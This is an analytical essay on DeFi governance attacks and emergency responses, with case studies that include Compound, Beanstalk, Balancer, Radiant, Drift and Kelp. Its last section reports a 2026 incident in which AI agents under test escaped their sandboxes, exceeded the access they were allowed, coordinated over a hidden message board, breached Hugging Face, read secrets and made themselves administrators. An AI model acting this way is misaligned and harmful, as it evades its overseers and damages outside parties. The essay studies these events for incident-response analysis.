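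MakerDAO, which issues a dollar-linked currency called DAI, had a similar weakness but suffered no theft. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, reports that researchers warned MakerDAO in February 2020 that an attacker with enough of its MKR voting tokens could take about $500 million in collateral and create unlimited DAI. At that time, flash loans could supply the votes. That October, a group called BProtocol borrowed ether in a flash loan, used it as collateral to borrow MKR, and voted with the MKR to get a proposal through faster.

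BProtocol could win the vote this way but could only schedule the change, not put it into effect in the same transaction. Because of that delay, MakerDAO could still have reacted to a hostile proposal, which Beanstalk could not do 18 months later. MakerDAO later added safeguards, including a longer timelock, which gives holders more time to notice a hostile vote but also delays any urgent repair that has to pass through it.

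A hurried vote also favours large holders who really own their tokens. Solend, a lending service on the Solana blockchain, held such a vote on 19 June 2022. One borrower had a loan so large that a further fall in prices might have forced Solend's software to sell a huge amount of collateral at once. The team asked token holders for emergency power to take over the borrower's account, and the proposal passed within a day, with one large holder casting most of the votes. After an outcry, a second vote withdrew the power the next day, before anybody had used it. If the team had acted on the first result at once, the second vote would have come too late to protect the borrower.

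### Hostile votes under ordinary rules

In May 2023 an attacker took over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, without using a flash loan or an emergency rule. The attacker bought some of its voting tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the holders had already accepted. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that the new version contained a function for deleting its own code. After the holders approved it, the attacker deleted the code, replaced it with different code and used that to withdraw tokens. A longer wait would have helped only if somebody had checked the code again after the vote. It would be safer for the software to reject any code that has changed since the vote.

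In Compound's second crisis, a pseudonymous trader called Humpy led a group known as the Golden Boys, which wanted the DAO to put 499,000 COMP into an investment product for a year. The tokens were worth about $24 million, or 5 percent of Compound's treasury. The plan involved no trick with the code, and whether it was an attack is disputed, as *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* acknowledges. But the same article found that the DAO could get the tokens back only if the group's keyholders allowed it, and that those keyholders could decide who voted with COMP deposited in the product.

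A version of the plan submitted on 15 July 2024 failed by 118,530 votes to 578,660, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). The group tried again on 24 July with Proposal 289. Pahari and colleagues found that 563,591 of the votes in favor arrived in the last 34 minutes of voting, which had been open since Thursday night. Until then the proposal had about 118,600 votes in favor, almost exactly as many as the failed version and far below the quorum of 400,000. It passed on Sunday 28 July by 682,191 to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*.

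The group had been preparing for months. Pahari and colleagues traced its purchases to 29 addresses and put its holdings at more than 680,000 COMP, including some borrowed tokens, while people on Compound's forum suspected about 325,000. Pahari and colleagues attribute the result partly to apathy, and state that fewer people voted against each successive proposal. But in the published counts, the votes against rose from 578,660 to 633,636 between the last two attempts. A better explanation is that the opponents did not know how many votes they had to beat until it was too late to find more of their own.

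Three of the 48 DAOs, Angle, Origin and Frax, extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, as the Compound proposal did. On the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. Either rule would have given opponents of the Compound proposal a chance to respond to the late votes, without delaying proposals that reach their quorum early.

Compound's two-day timelock gave it time to negotiate. The Defiant's *Compound Agrees to Distribute 30% of Reserves to COMP Stakers* reports that Compound offered to create a product that would pay 30 percent of the protocol's reserves each year to people who locked up their COMP, if Humpy cancelled Proposal 289 by the end of 29 July. Humpy missed the deadline but accepted the idea, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024), and Tally lists the proposal as cancelled.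 The $24 million stayed in the treasury in exchange for a concession that benefited anyone who locked up COMP, not just the Golden Boys.

If the result had taken effect on Sunday night, the opponents would have had nothing left to bargain over. But the two-day timelock was still too short for holders to reverse the decision themselves, because a new vote takes about a week. Nobody else could veto it, so the opponents could only negotiate or sell. Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product* reports that the opponents drafted two defensive measures, neither of which would have stopped Proposal 289. Compound later gave somebody the power to veto proposals. Without a veto, voters can reverse a decision before it takes effect only if the timelock is longer than a full vote.

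Indexed Finance, a small portfolio-management DAO, escaped this problem by luck. In November 2023 its holders narrowly defeated an attacker who had bought tokens to take the treasury. Fearing another attempt, they proposed to lock the treasury permanently, so that nobody could reach it. A second attacker then appeared with more tokens, but a day too late to vote on that plan, which would take effect before the attacker's own proposal. Neither side wanted the money locked away, so the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. If the holders had made their proposal two days later, they would have had no threat to bargain with.

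Compound, where a slow vote had proved so costly in 2021, was thus vulnerable to a hostile vote three years later. A buyer with enough patience could become one of its largest voters without anyone knowing, although Tally had argued for shorter delays on the assumption that concentrated voting power makes takeovers harder.

### Delays that hold the attacker

The 2016 theft from The DAO, the first organisation of its kind on Ethereum, is the best-known case in which a delay made recovery possible. On 17 June an attacker exploited a bug in its code to take about $50 million in ether. Under The DAO's rules, members who wanted to leave had to move their money into a "child DAO" and wait before withdrawing it. The attacker's ether also went into a child DAO, where it was stuck for several weeks.

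The Ethereum community used those weeks to argue about whether to reverse the theft. On 20 July most of it switched to a new version of the blockchain on which the attacker no longer had the money. This is called a hard fork, because anyone who refuses to switch carries on with the old version. Some people did refuse, and their version became known as Ethereum Classic. If the attacker had been able to sell the ether on the first day, innocent buyers would have owned much of it by July, and reversing the theft would have meant taking it from them.

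This wait was useful because it applied to the attacker's withdrawals. The computer scientists Eyal and Sirer proposed deliberately building such a wait into DAOs, an idea that Feichtinger and colleagues discuss. Outgoing payments would sit in a buffer for, say, 24 hours, during which the software or a majority of members could reverse them. The buffer would also delay honest payments, which a savings fund could probably tolerate but a busy exchange could not.

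In recent cases, somebody has usually had to impose the delay after the theft. When thieves robbed Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, in May 2025, a freeze stopped $162 million of the stolen money from moving, and a vote backed by 90.9 percent of the network's stake then approved its recovery. After an attack on the trading service Balancer that November, a small board stopped several tokens from leaving Gnosis Chain, another network. A hard fork in December, which Elem and Talmon say took about 30 days, recovered $9.4 million. Once the money is frozen, a month of voting keeps its owners from using it but gives the thief no further chance to move it.

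Only five of the same paper's 52 verified cases were decided by vote. Those five had a success rate of 87.8 percent, the highest of any group, but most of them concerned recovery after somebody else had contained the damage, or a mixture of containment and recovery. They therefore provide little evidence of whether a vote can stop a loss in progress.

There is almost no evidence on votes to shut a whole system down, because DAOs hardly ever hold them. MakerDAO had a mechanism that let token holders close the entire service and return the collateral to its users. Elem and Talmon found no major service that had carried out such a shutdown by vote during a crisis. They attribute this to the risk of someone triggering a shutdown maliciously and the great difficulty of unwinding everything at once. MakerDAO, now called Sky, has since retired its mechanism.

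### How often do hostile votes succeed?

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 real incidents. Fourteen involved control of large numbers of tokens, four involved bribery, nine exploited faulty code, and nine took advantage of voters' habits or of the websites they used to vote. Some incidents belong to more than one group.

Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 cases and judged that better voting rules would have prevented 16. Six of the 16 came from bugs in the voting software. In the other ten, somebody acquired enough tokens to win, or tried to, and five of those attempts failed. In all five failed attempts, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Pahari and colleagues conclude that DAOs badly need such oversight. But ten cases are too few to show how much a veto helps, and a veto may go unused. Yuan Finance had someone who could veto proposals in 2021,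 but the hostile proposal still went through.

A voting delay does no good if nobody is watching. Synthetify, a dormant DAO on Solana, kept every vote open for seven days. In 2023 an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months, saw that nobody else voted on them, and then hid code to take the DAO's funds in another proposal. At Build Finance in February 2022, members noticed a takeover attempt and voted it down. The attacker moved the tokens to a different wallet and tried again the next day. Nobody noticed the second proposal, and the attacker took about $470,000.

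Such inattention is common. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 26 DAOs, all of which kept voting open for at least a couple of days, and found that on average only 5 percent of all tokens were used in recent votes. In six of the DAOs, at least one account held more tokens than all holders combined had registered for voting, so its owner could have taken control by registering those tokens shortly before a vote.

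This evidence doesn't give a reliable rate of attack. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) covers 16,427 DAOs and 122,307 proposals. Dividing that number of DAOs by the 28 incidents Feichtinger and colleagues found gives about one incident per 590 DAOs. But many DAOs have nothing worth stealing, and Feichtinger and colleagues searched the web and asked experts to find incidents, so they would have missed unpublicised thefts. The larger study also found that 99 percent of DAOs publish no documentation of how they make decisions, which makes it hard to tell how long their delays are supposed to be.

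It is even less clear how often delays help honest people correct their own mistakes. Pahari and colleagues mention nine Aave proposals that were cancelled after they passed, and note that a change in the market can be reason enough to cancel. They also count seven DAOs, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, that had all the weaknesses behind Proposal 289: anyone could buy votes, nothing prevented a last-minute surprise, and nobody could veto the result. They selected their DAOs in May 2024, so some of the seven may have changed their rules since.

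### Why one delay cannot serve both purposes

The cases differ in where the delay fell and in who had to wait.

| Case | Delay that mattered | Money at stake | With a shorter delay | With a longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound, 2021 | Seven days for any repair | About $66m still missing in mid-October | At least $27m fewer wrong claims if repaired within three days | Up to $43m more exposed to claims |
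| Beanstalk, 2022 | None between vote and effect | About $77m stolen | No shorter delay possible | A few hours and a recount would have defeated the flash loan |
| Compound, 2024 | Two days after the vote | About $24m kept | No time to negotiate | More than a week would have allowed a new vote |
| MakerDAO, 2020 | Gap between vote and effect | Nothing lost; about $500m at risk earlier that year | Borrowed votes could have taken effect at once | Urgent repairs would have taken longer |
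| The DAO, 2016 | Several weeks before the attacker could withdraw | About $50m recovered | The attacker could have sold the ether before the fork | More time to agree on the fork |

The two Compound cases are the easiest to compare because they happened in the same DAO under similar rules. If Compound had responded to the 2021 leak by cutting its whole process to one day, the next such repair would have arrived in time to prevent most of the damage. But Proposal 289 could then have gone from submission to payment in a day, before its opponents had organised or offered a deal. If Compound had instead responded to Proposal 289 by extending the process to three weeks, voters could have reversed a hostile decision, but a leak like the one in 2021 would have continued for three weeks.

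No single delay setting works for both situations. Waiting keeps the money where it is when the decision itself is the danger, but it lets the loss continue when losses are already under way. A timelock that applies to every decision delays hostile proposals and repairs alike, and a vote to shorten it would help hostile proposals as much as repairs.

However, the delay can depend on what a decision does. Compound's pause guardian can act without a vote, while changes to borrowing limits still take seven days, according to OpenZeppelin's *Compound Case Study*. If a few people had held a similar power over rewards in September 2021, they could have stopped the payouts that night and left the holders a week to agree on the repair. They might not have noticed the leak or acted in time, though.

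## How well do small emergency groups stop losses in DeFi?

A small group with the power to pause Compound's rewards might have stopped the 2021 leak within hours. Elem and Talmon's data on 705 incidents give some idea of how often such groups manage that. Ten of the incidents were collapses of a whole economic design, such as the failures of the Terra currency and the FTX exchange. These cost $61.8 billion, and no pause could have prevented them. Another 94, which cost $7.4 billion, were frauds, phishing thefts and similar cases in which nobody had a technical means of intervening. The remaining 601, which cost $9.6 billion, were technical exploits that an emergency mechanism could in principle have limited.

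People used an emergency mechanism in 130 of the 601 incidents, or 22 percent. Those incidents account for $7.5 billion, or 78 percent of the losses, so people mostly intervene when a theft is large. Fewer than 50 incidents make up about 80 percent of the money lost, so an emergency group is useful mainly in a few very large thefts. Elem and Talmon also argue that the losses follow a power law, citing a statistical test with a p-value below 0.001. In a test of fit, a p-value that low normally counts against the proposed curve, though the losses are heavily concentrated either way.

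### The fastest groups have the lowest scores

For 52 of the 130 interventions, Elem and Talmon verified who decided, how long it took and what came of it.

| Who decided | Cases | Typical containment time | Average success score | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
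| Full vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The success column shows the average of the scores given to each case, not the percentage of interventions that worked. The five votes scored 100, 73, 100, 66 and 100, which average 87.8. Each score appears to be the share of the money saved. For example, the 73 is for the Cetus theft, in which about $162 million of $220 million could still be recovered when the vote began.

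Votes score so high mainly because most of them, including the one on Cetus, decided what to do with money that was already trapped. A vote that starts after the money is trapped can take a month and still score 100.

Only one of the five clearly dealt with an ongoing danger. In March 2023, the dollar-linked token USDC fell below a dollar, and MakerDAO's voters passed emergency limits on the part of its system that exchanged DAI for USDC. Votes can occasionally be quick, too. After the Kelp theft, voters at Sky (formerly MakerDAO) disabled its rsETH-linked routes within about 17 hours, according to the community timeline *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026).

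The gap between keyholders and delegated bodies is hard to interpret. There are only nine delegated cases, so two scoring 100 instead of zero would account for the whole gap. Some of the labels also depend on judgement. After a reviewer questioned the success rate for votes, Elem and Talmon reclassified two cases from that group. They moved a pause by Aave's guardian to the delegated bodies and a response led by a core team to the keyholders. Their examples of delegated action include Poly Network, where the thief returned $611 million in 2021. If that case is among the nine, it accounts for more than two-thirds of the $0.88 billion in the table, but an emergency group can take little credit for money the thief chose to return.

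These incidents also weren't assigned to groups at random. Keyholders handle most of the routine emergencies, including those at small projects that notice a theft only after the money is gone. A service large enough to have a council probably also pays for better monitoring. So the figures don't show what would happen if the same service replaced its keyholders with a council. They also don't show that speed saves money, since the slower of the three groups did better. Testing that would require comparing fast and slow responses to similar attacks.

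The results are also more uneven than the averages suggest. When Elem and Talmon sorted cases by how much the intervention stopped, the median score was 25.8 percent for actions against a single account or feature and 10.0 percent for those against a whole service or network, while the averages were 43.5 and 40.4 percent. At least half of the broad interventions therefore saved a tenth of the money or less, and a minority of near-complete successes raised the average. The median times in this comparison were 90 minutes for narrow actions and 114 minutes for broad ones, which is surprisingly long if three-quarters of all the cases have a median of 30 minutes.

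The selection of cases probably makes emergency groups look more effective than they are. Elem and Talmon verified the 52 cases using official post-mortems and forum discussions, and a team whose pause worked has more reason to publish a detailed timeline. The 471 eligible exploits without an intervention are not counted as failures. In some of them nobody had the power to act, but in others a group may have had the power and failed to collect its signatures in time, which a high threshold makes more likely.

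The results look worse when weighted by money. *Legitimate Overrides*, the forum post that introduced the dataset, reports that people tried to intervene in cases covering 80.6 percent of the money at risk but recovered only 26.5 percent of the total, or about a third of the money in those cases. The post also reports that the success rate rose from 10.9 percent in 2024 to 82.5 percent in 2025, and interprets this as a sign that the industry is becoming more professional. Because losses are so concentrated, a few large cases could account for much of that increase.

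### Why Arbitrum's council needs a day

L2BEAT, which sees several councils at work day to day, reports in *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) that actions by Arbitrum's delegated nine-of-12 council take at least 24 hours on average and typically more. That is at least 16 times as long as the slower end of Elem and Talmon's range.

Most of the difference comes from what the signers have to approve. A pause does one thing, using code written and tested long before the emergency, so a signer only has to judge whether the danger is real. Arbitrum's council acts by changing the network's core software, and new software can do anything, including let someone steal everything on the network. A careful signer therefore has to read the code, simulate it and confirm that the transaction on the signing device is the one they reviewed. Arbitrum's voters now choose members largely for their ability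 to do this independently. L2BEAT adds that some members may be uncomfortable signing under pressure.

The waiting-time formula supports the same conclusion. Collecting nine of 12 signatures would take 24 hours only if each member took about 19 hours on average, much longer than most people take to answer an urgent call. However, L2BEAT's average seems to include routine actions, so the council may be somewhat faster in a crisis.

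The one well-documented recent emergency handled by Arbitrum's Security Council does not suggest that it acts quickly. The council froze the Kelp attacker's ether 58 hours after the theft. Arbitrum's contributors prepared code that, in one step, added a function that could impersonate any address, used it to move the attacker's ether, and then removed it. MetaTrader's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* quotes a council member, Griff Green, on "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political". A group deciding whether to press a pause button would have had much less to debate.

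The freeze succeeded partly because the attacker did not move the ether for more than two days. Galaxy reports that the attacker began moving the remaining funds to new wallets immediately after the freeze. By 22 April, according to BlockSec, about 46 percent of the proceeds had been or were being dispersed across 103 addresses. An attacker who expected the council to act could have moved the frozen ether just as easily.

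Lewellen's guide to running emergency councils suggests, for example, that members commit to pausing a service within 30 minutes of detecting a severe exploit and to reviewing a proposed repair within 48 hours. These targets are close to the times that keyholders and Arbitrum's council actually take. The guide also suggests requiring a simple majority for a pause and a higher threshold for an upgrade.

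The slow checking does provide protection. L2BEAT says it is arguably infeasible to pressure Arbitrum's council members into signing a malicious proposal they have not read. It notes that attackers often target multisig signers but have not yet succeeded against the councils of networks like Arbitrum.

A high threshold also protects the voters. Arbitrum's council can veto a proposal that token holders have passed, but a veto also takes nine signatures. If the company running the network wanted to block a popular proposal, four members could prevent the veto by not signing, so token holders need to elect only four members they trust. The same four could hold up an urgent repair, which is one reason L2BEAT recommends giving the power to pause to somebody else.

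### The Balancer pools that nobody could stop

The theft from Balancer on 3 November 2025 comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same flaw existed in pools that the team could pause and in pools that it could not. Balancer's users deposit tokens in shared pools, and the software calculates the value of each share. In one type of pool, it always rounded certain amounts down. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, the attacker first reduced a pool's balances until the rounding mattered, then made more than 65 tiny trades in a single transaction. Each trade made the software price the pool's shares slightly below the value of the tokens behind them, and the attacker kept the difference.

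Balancer's designers let the team pause these pools only during a fixed period. After that, nobody could interfere with a pool, which was meant to reassure depositors. The period had ended for the older version-5 pools but not for version 6. "Any pools that could be paused have been paused," the company wrote that day, according to Payment Expert (2025).

The monitoring firm Hypernative detected the first abnormal trades at 07:46 UTC. Its emergency controls took effect within 20 minutes, and a minute later every version-6 pool that Balancer could pause had stopped. According to Balancer's preliminary account, reported by ForkLog, version 5 took most of the damage and version 6 avoided heavy losses.

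This is good evidence for having a pause but weaker evidence for having a group decide when to use it. ForkLog describes the pause as automatic, but Elem and Talmon write that the team triggered it after Hypernative's alert. If software triggered the pause, the 20 minutes include no time for people to agree.

The pause may not be the only reason the newer pools were spared. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* that the attacker took $128.64 million across six networks in under 30 minutes. The newer version-6 pools were open for most of that time, so the attacker may have preferred the older ones.

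The pause was more clearly useful against copycats. The attacker had left a helper program on the blockchain where anyone could read it, and the first copycat struck at 08:39, more than half an hour after the version-6 pools had closed. At 10:12, Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported security firms' warning that money was still leaving. Another 27 services had copied Balancer's code, including the flaw. One of them ran on the Berachain network, whose validators (the operators who process its transactions) stopped the entire blockchain about two hours after the attack began and later recovered $12.86 million.

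AMBCrypto reports that, by Balancer's final account, $121.1 million was stolen and $45.7 million, equal to 38 percent of that amount, was protected or recovered. The second figure includes money that volunteers reached before the attacker did and money saved by StakeWise's emergency multisig, so the pause alone saved less.

The company behind the Sonic network responded reasonably fast to the same attack, using a new function to freeze the attacker's addresses within two hours, but the attacker still got away with 78.5 percent of the money there. Many tokens let their owners sign a permission for another address to move them. The freeze stopped the attacker's address from sending tokens but did not cancel these permissions, so a second address could collect the tokens. Freezing one account disrupts fewer bystanders than stopping a whole service, but it works only if the designer has anticipated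 every way to move money out of that account.

### Radiant and the pause that changed nothing

A fast response prevented almost none of the losses in the October 2024 theft from Radiant Capital, a lending service that ran on several networks. But Elem and Talmon treat the response as a successful use of a delegated body. In their account, the exploit began at 15:46 UTC, Radiant's council had contained it on all networks by 17:40, and the team had removed the compromised signers by 22:10.

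Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack* gives the transaction times for a less encouraging case. The attackers emptied Radiant's markets on Arbitrum in a single transaction at 17:09:18. Radiant's automated system paused its Ethereum lending pool 17 seconds later and its pool on BNB Chain, another network, five seconds after that. Few emergency responses have been faster. But 80 seconds after the pause on BNB Chain, the attackers emptied the markets there too and took about $18 million.

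The pause failed because the attackers had gained control of the contract that decides which software the lending pool runs, and they replaced the paused version with their own. To stop them, Radiant would have had to remove the compromised signers from the multisig. It did that 4 hours and 27 minutes after the Arbitrum theft, on BNB Chain, Ethereum and Base. Hacken sells a product that removes signers automatically, so it has an interest in this explanation, but anyone can check the times on the blockchain.

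Radiant's containment time could therefore be 22 seconds, 31 minutes, nearly two hours or more than four, depending on the starting point and which action counts as containment. Elem and Talmon's interval is 114 minutes, the same as their median for interventions against a whole service or network, so Radiant may be the median case. By 17:40 the attackers had emptied both markets. The remaining danger was to users who had given Radiant's software standing permission to move their tokens, and those users lost another $5 million to $6 million.

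Radiant never really recovered. The Defiant's *Radiant Capital Winds Down to a $2M Husk* reports that Radiant, which once held more than $300 million, had $2.21 million left 20 months later.

### When attackers supply the signatures

The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen* reports that Radiant's attackers compromised three developers, all long-standing contributors. Malware on the developers' computers showed them a legitimate transaction while sending a different one to their signing devices. When a transaction appeared to fail, as transactions sometimes do, the developers signed again, and the attackers collected another signature. The attackers could therefore get signatures without persuading anybody that there was an emergency.

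According to Halborn, the multisig needed three signatures from 11 people, which gave the attackers many targets. If each member has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, as Buterin assumes, at least three are compromised 9 percent of the time in a group of 11 but 0.9 percent of the time in a group of five. Adding signers without raising the threshold therefore makes a group easier to take over, though it also lets the group respond more quickly.

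In 2022, thieves stole enough of the Ronin bridge's validator keys to approve withdrawals themselves. Ronin's defenders later froze part of the money, but nobody had noticed the theft for six days, which limited how much they could recover. Requiring several signatures no longer protected users once the thieves held enough keys, and the signatures made the theft look like an ordinary withdrawal.

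BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) describes an attack on Drift, which runs a trading service on Solana. Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could change the system's administrator with no delay. The attackers used misleading requests to get two members to sign transactions that would make this change, so they did not need to steal keys or exploit faulty software.

Signatures on Solana normally expire within minutes. These signatures used a feature called a durable nonce, which is intended for people who sign offline and keeps a signature valid until somebody cancels it. By 23 March 2026 the attackers had the signatures they needed. Four days later a planned change of council members made those signatures useless, but by 30 March the attackers had obtained new ones. BlockSec suggests that the change itself may have helped them, because members expect unusual signing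 requests when a council is being reorganised.

At about 16:05 UTC on 1 April, the attackers submitted two of the signed transactions and took control. They made the system accept a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral, inflated its price, relaxed the withdrawal limits and borrowed real assets against it. They removed $285.3 million in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. Drift confirmed the rapid takeover of the council's powers in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), and said it had found no evidence of a software flaw or stolen recovery phrases.

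So groups called "security councils" can differ widely in how safe they are. Arbitrum's has never lost control of its powers, while Drift's lost all of its powers to attackers who obtained two signatures. Requiring more signatures would have made the attack harder. But a waiting period for changes of administrator would have helped more, because the other three members would have had time to notice and cancel the change. This waiting period need not delay emergency pauses.

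L2BEAT warns of a related trick, in which an attacker could invent an emergency, or cause a small one, and then press the members to approve a "fix" before they had read it. The Drift theft is not a clear example, because the signers seem to have thought they were approving routine business. Any group that can install new code in an emergency still faces this risk, because the urgency that justifies signing quickly also discourages checking.

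### Kelp's three minutes

Kelp's keyholders did much better two and a half weeks after the Drift theft. According to *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit*, they froze the attacker's receiving address almost 48 minutes after the first theft and less than three and a half minutes before the next attempt failed. The technology chief of the security firm Cyvers puts the margin at three minutes in Analytics Insight's *Kelp DAO Hack Drains $293 Million and Triggers DeFi Contagion Fears*. Waiting four more minutes for a signature would have cost about $95 million.

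The freeze saved about a quarter of the 156,500 tokens the attacker tried to take. It did nothing about the first 116,500, because the attacker had used some of them to borrow more than 52,000 ether on Aave within about eight minutes of the theft, more than an hour before Aave froze its rsETH markets. Galaxy estimated that Aave might never collect $123.7 million to $230.1 million of its debts, depending on how the losses were shared.

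| Case | How long the main theft took | First effective stop | What the stop protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiant, 2024 | About 100 seconds | Removal of signers after 4 h 27 min | Little, since both markets were already empty |
| Balancer, 2025 | Under 30 minutes | Pause of newer pools after about 21 minutes | Money in the newer pools |
| Drift, 2026 | About 12 minutes | None in time | Nothing |
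| Kelp, 2026 | One transaction | Freeze after 48 minutes | 40,000 tokens, worth about $95 million |

A group acting in the typical 30 minutes would not have prevented the main theft in any of these cases. It could have protected only the money the attacker had not yet reached. The same thing happened at Cork Protocol in May 2025, where the team paused its remaining markets within about an hour, after the attacker had emptied the first one. A human group is therefore most useful when an attack comes in stages, when others are likely to copy it, or when the stolen money has to pass through something the group controls.

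### The case against any pause

Some people in DeFi would prefer that nobody had these powers. After Arbitrum's freeze, critics argued that a network where nine people can move anybody's money is marketed as decentralised but isn't. jemhs, a lawyer who advises blockchain projects and largely defends the freeze, accepts their main point, that a network that can intervene against a criminal can in principle intervene against anyone. Having no keys would also remove the risk that a court or government puts pressure on the people who hold them, or that an attacker deceives those people, as happened at Drift.

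These powers are also more common than many users realise. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found 16 able to freeze funds and another 19 that could add that ability with small changes. People who chose a service because they believed its rules could not change have reason to object when they learn that a few keyholders can suspend those rules.

Opponents of pause powers can point to an alternative that needs no emergency decision. Under a system called the Credible Layer, a service writes down conditions that must always hold, and the network's operator simulates each transaction and discards any that would break them. The check happens before the transaction takes effect, so there is no delay. The Linea network adopted the system in January 2026. Elem and Talmon credit it with "zero false positives by construction", but this is true only if the conditions are right, since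 a badly written condition would block honest users every time.

Conditions written in advance would also miss dangers that nobody had foreseen. According to Rekt, Balancer's developers had noticed the rounding and commented in the code that they expected its impact to be minimal. They probably would not have written a condition to guard against it. Somebody also has to run the checks, so users must still trust the network's operator.

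The attackers at Drift and Radiant used powers to replace software and appoint administrators. A key that could only pause the service would not have let them take the money, so these losses are a weaker argument against pauses than they first appear.

Removing the power to pause a protocol does not remove human discretion. Nobody could pause Balancer's version-5 pools, whether to abuse the power or to protect depositors. Elsewhere that day, people improvised much broader responses. Berachain's validators stopped a whole blockchain, and validators on Polygon refused to process the attacker's transactions. When a thief took $197 million from the lender Euler in March 2023, Euler had no override that could act at once, and its users depended on private negotiations to get their money back. A pause with written limits gives users a better idea in advance of who might intervene and how.

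The objection is strongest where the power is large and hard to reverse, as with the shutdown module that MakerDAO retired. Sky's voters can still switch off individual parts of the system. When the Kelp theft made rsETH unsafe in April 2026, they disabled only the routes that depended on it.

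## How fast do AI incidents move, and where is the time lost?

The DeFi thefts took minutes, but the best-documented AI incident of 2026 developed over several weeks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.) OpenAI later published a technical report with a minute-by-minute table of events. The report shows fairly clearly how long OpenAI took to detect the problem, recognise it as serious and carry out the stop. It shows much less clearly how long OpenAI took to decide who could order a stop.

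### From the first warnings to the breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct internet connection. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Some of these may be impossible, and agents stuck on the unsolved tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. The agents shared a server that supplied software packages, and they misused it to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet.

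OpenAI had signs of this well before the breach. In late May, during earlier training runs, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found agents using the shared server as a message board. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, and they kept it until the volume of their activity knocked the server out late on 4 July.

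The next day, responders dealing with the outage discovered that agents had taken control of the server. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. But the leaders of this response did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), even though other responders had found it eight days earlier. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July.

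The breach of Hugging Face began three days later. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent got one of the company's servers to disclose confidential settings, and by 16:07 agents were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face ended the breach itself by cutting off network access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first disclosure.

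OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, and they set off another alert on 19 July.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event | Time since alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool flags unusual use of credentials | – |
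| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | An agent gains root, or complete control, on a host machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account for itself | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | An agent solves one of the test's tasks as intended | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |

The next day OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs and worked out that it was investigating the same attack as Hugging Face. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and using the model and others derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down one more, little-used version.

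### How quickly agents joined the attack

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

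OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, over 90 percent quickly joined in.

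The attack accelerated sharply. According to noze, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, including 1,135 on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, nearly seven times as many. Anyone who had judged the attack by the activity on 10 July would have badly underestimated the risk of waiting another day.

Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped by accident. Their runs all ended at the same moment, including those of all the central coordinators of the attack that Wijk and colleagues had identified. Nobody has explained why. Activity against Hugging Face fell, partly because these agents had stopped and partly because the agents were not finding what they wanted. noze gives 3,892 actions for that day, about half the previous day's total. But the agents still running, and others that joined them, could use what the rest had already learned, and early on 13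 July they copied Hugging Face's private source code. Stopping half of a group of agents that share their discoveries evidently prevents much less than half of the harm.

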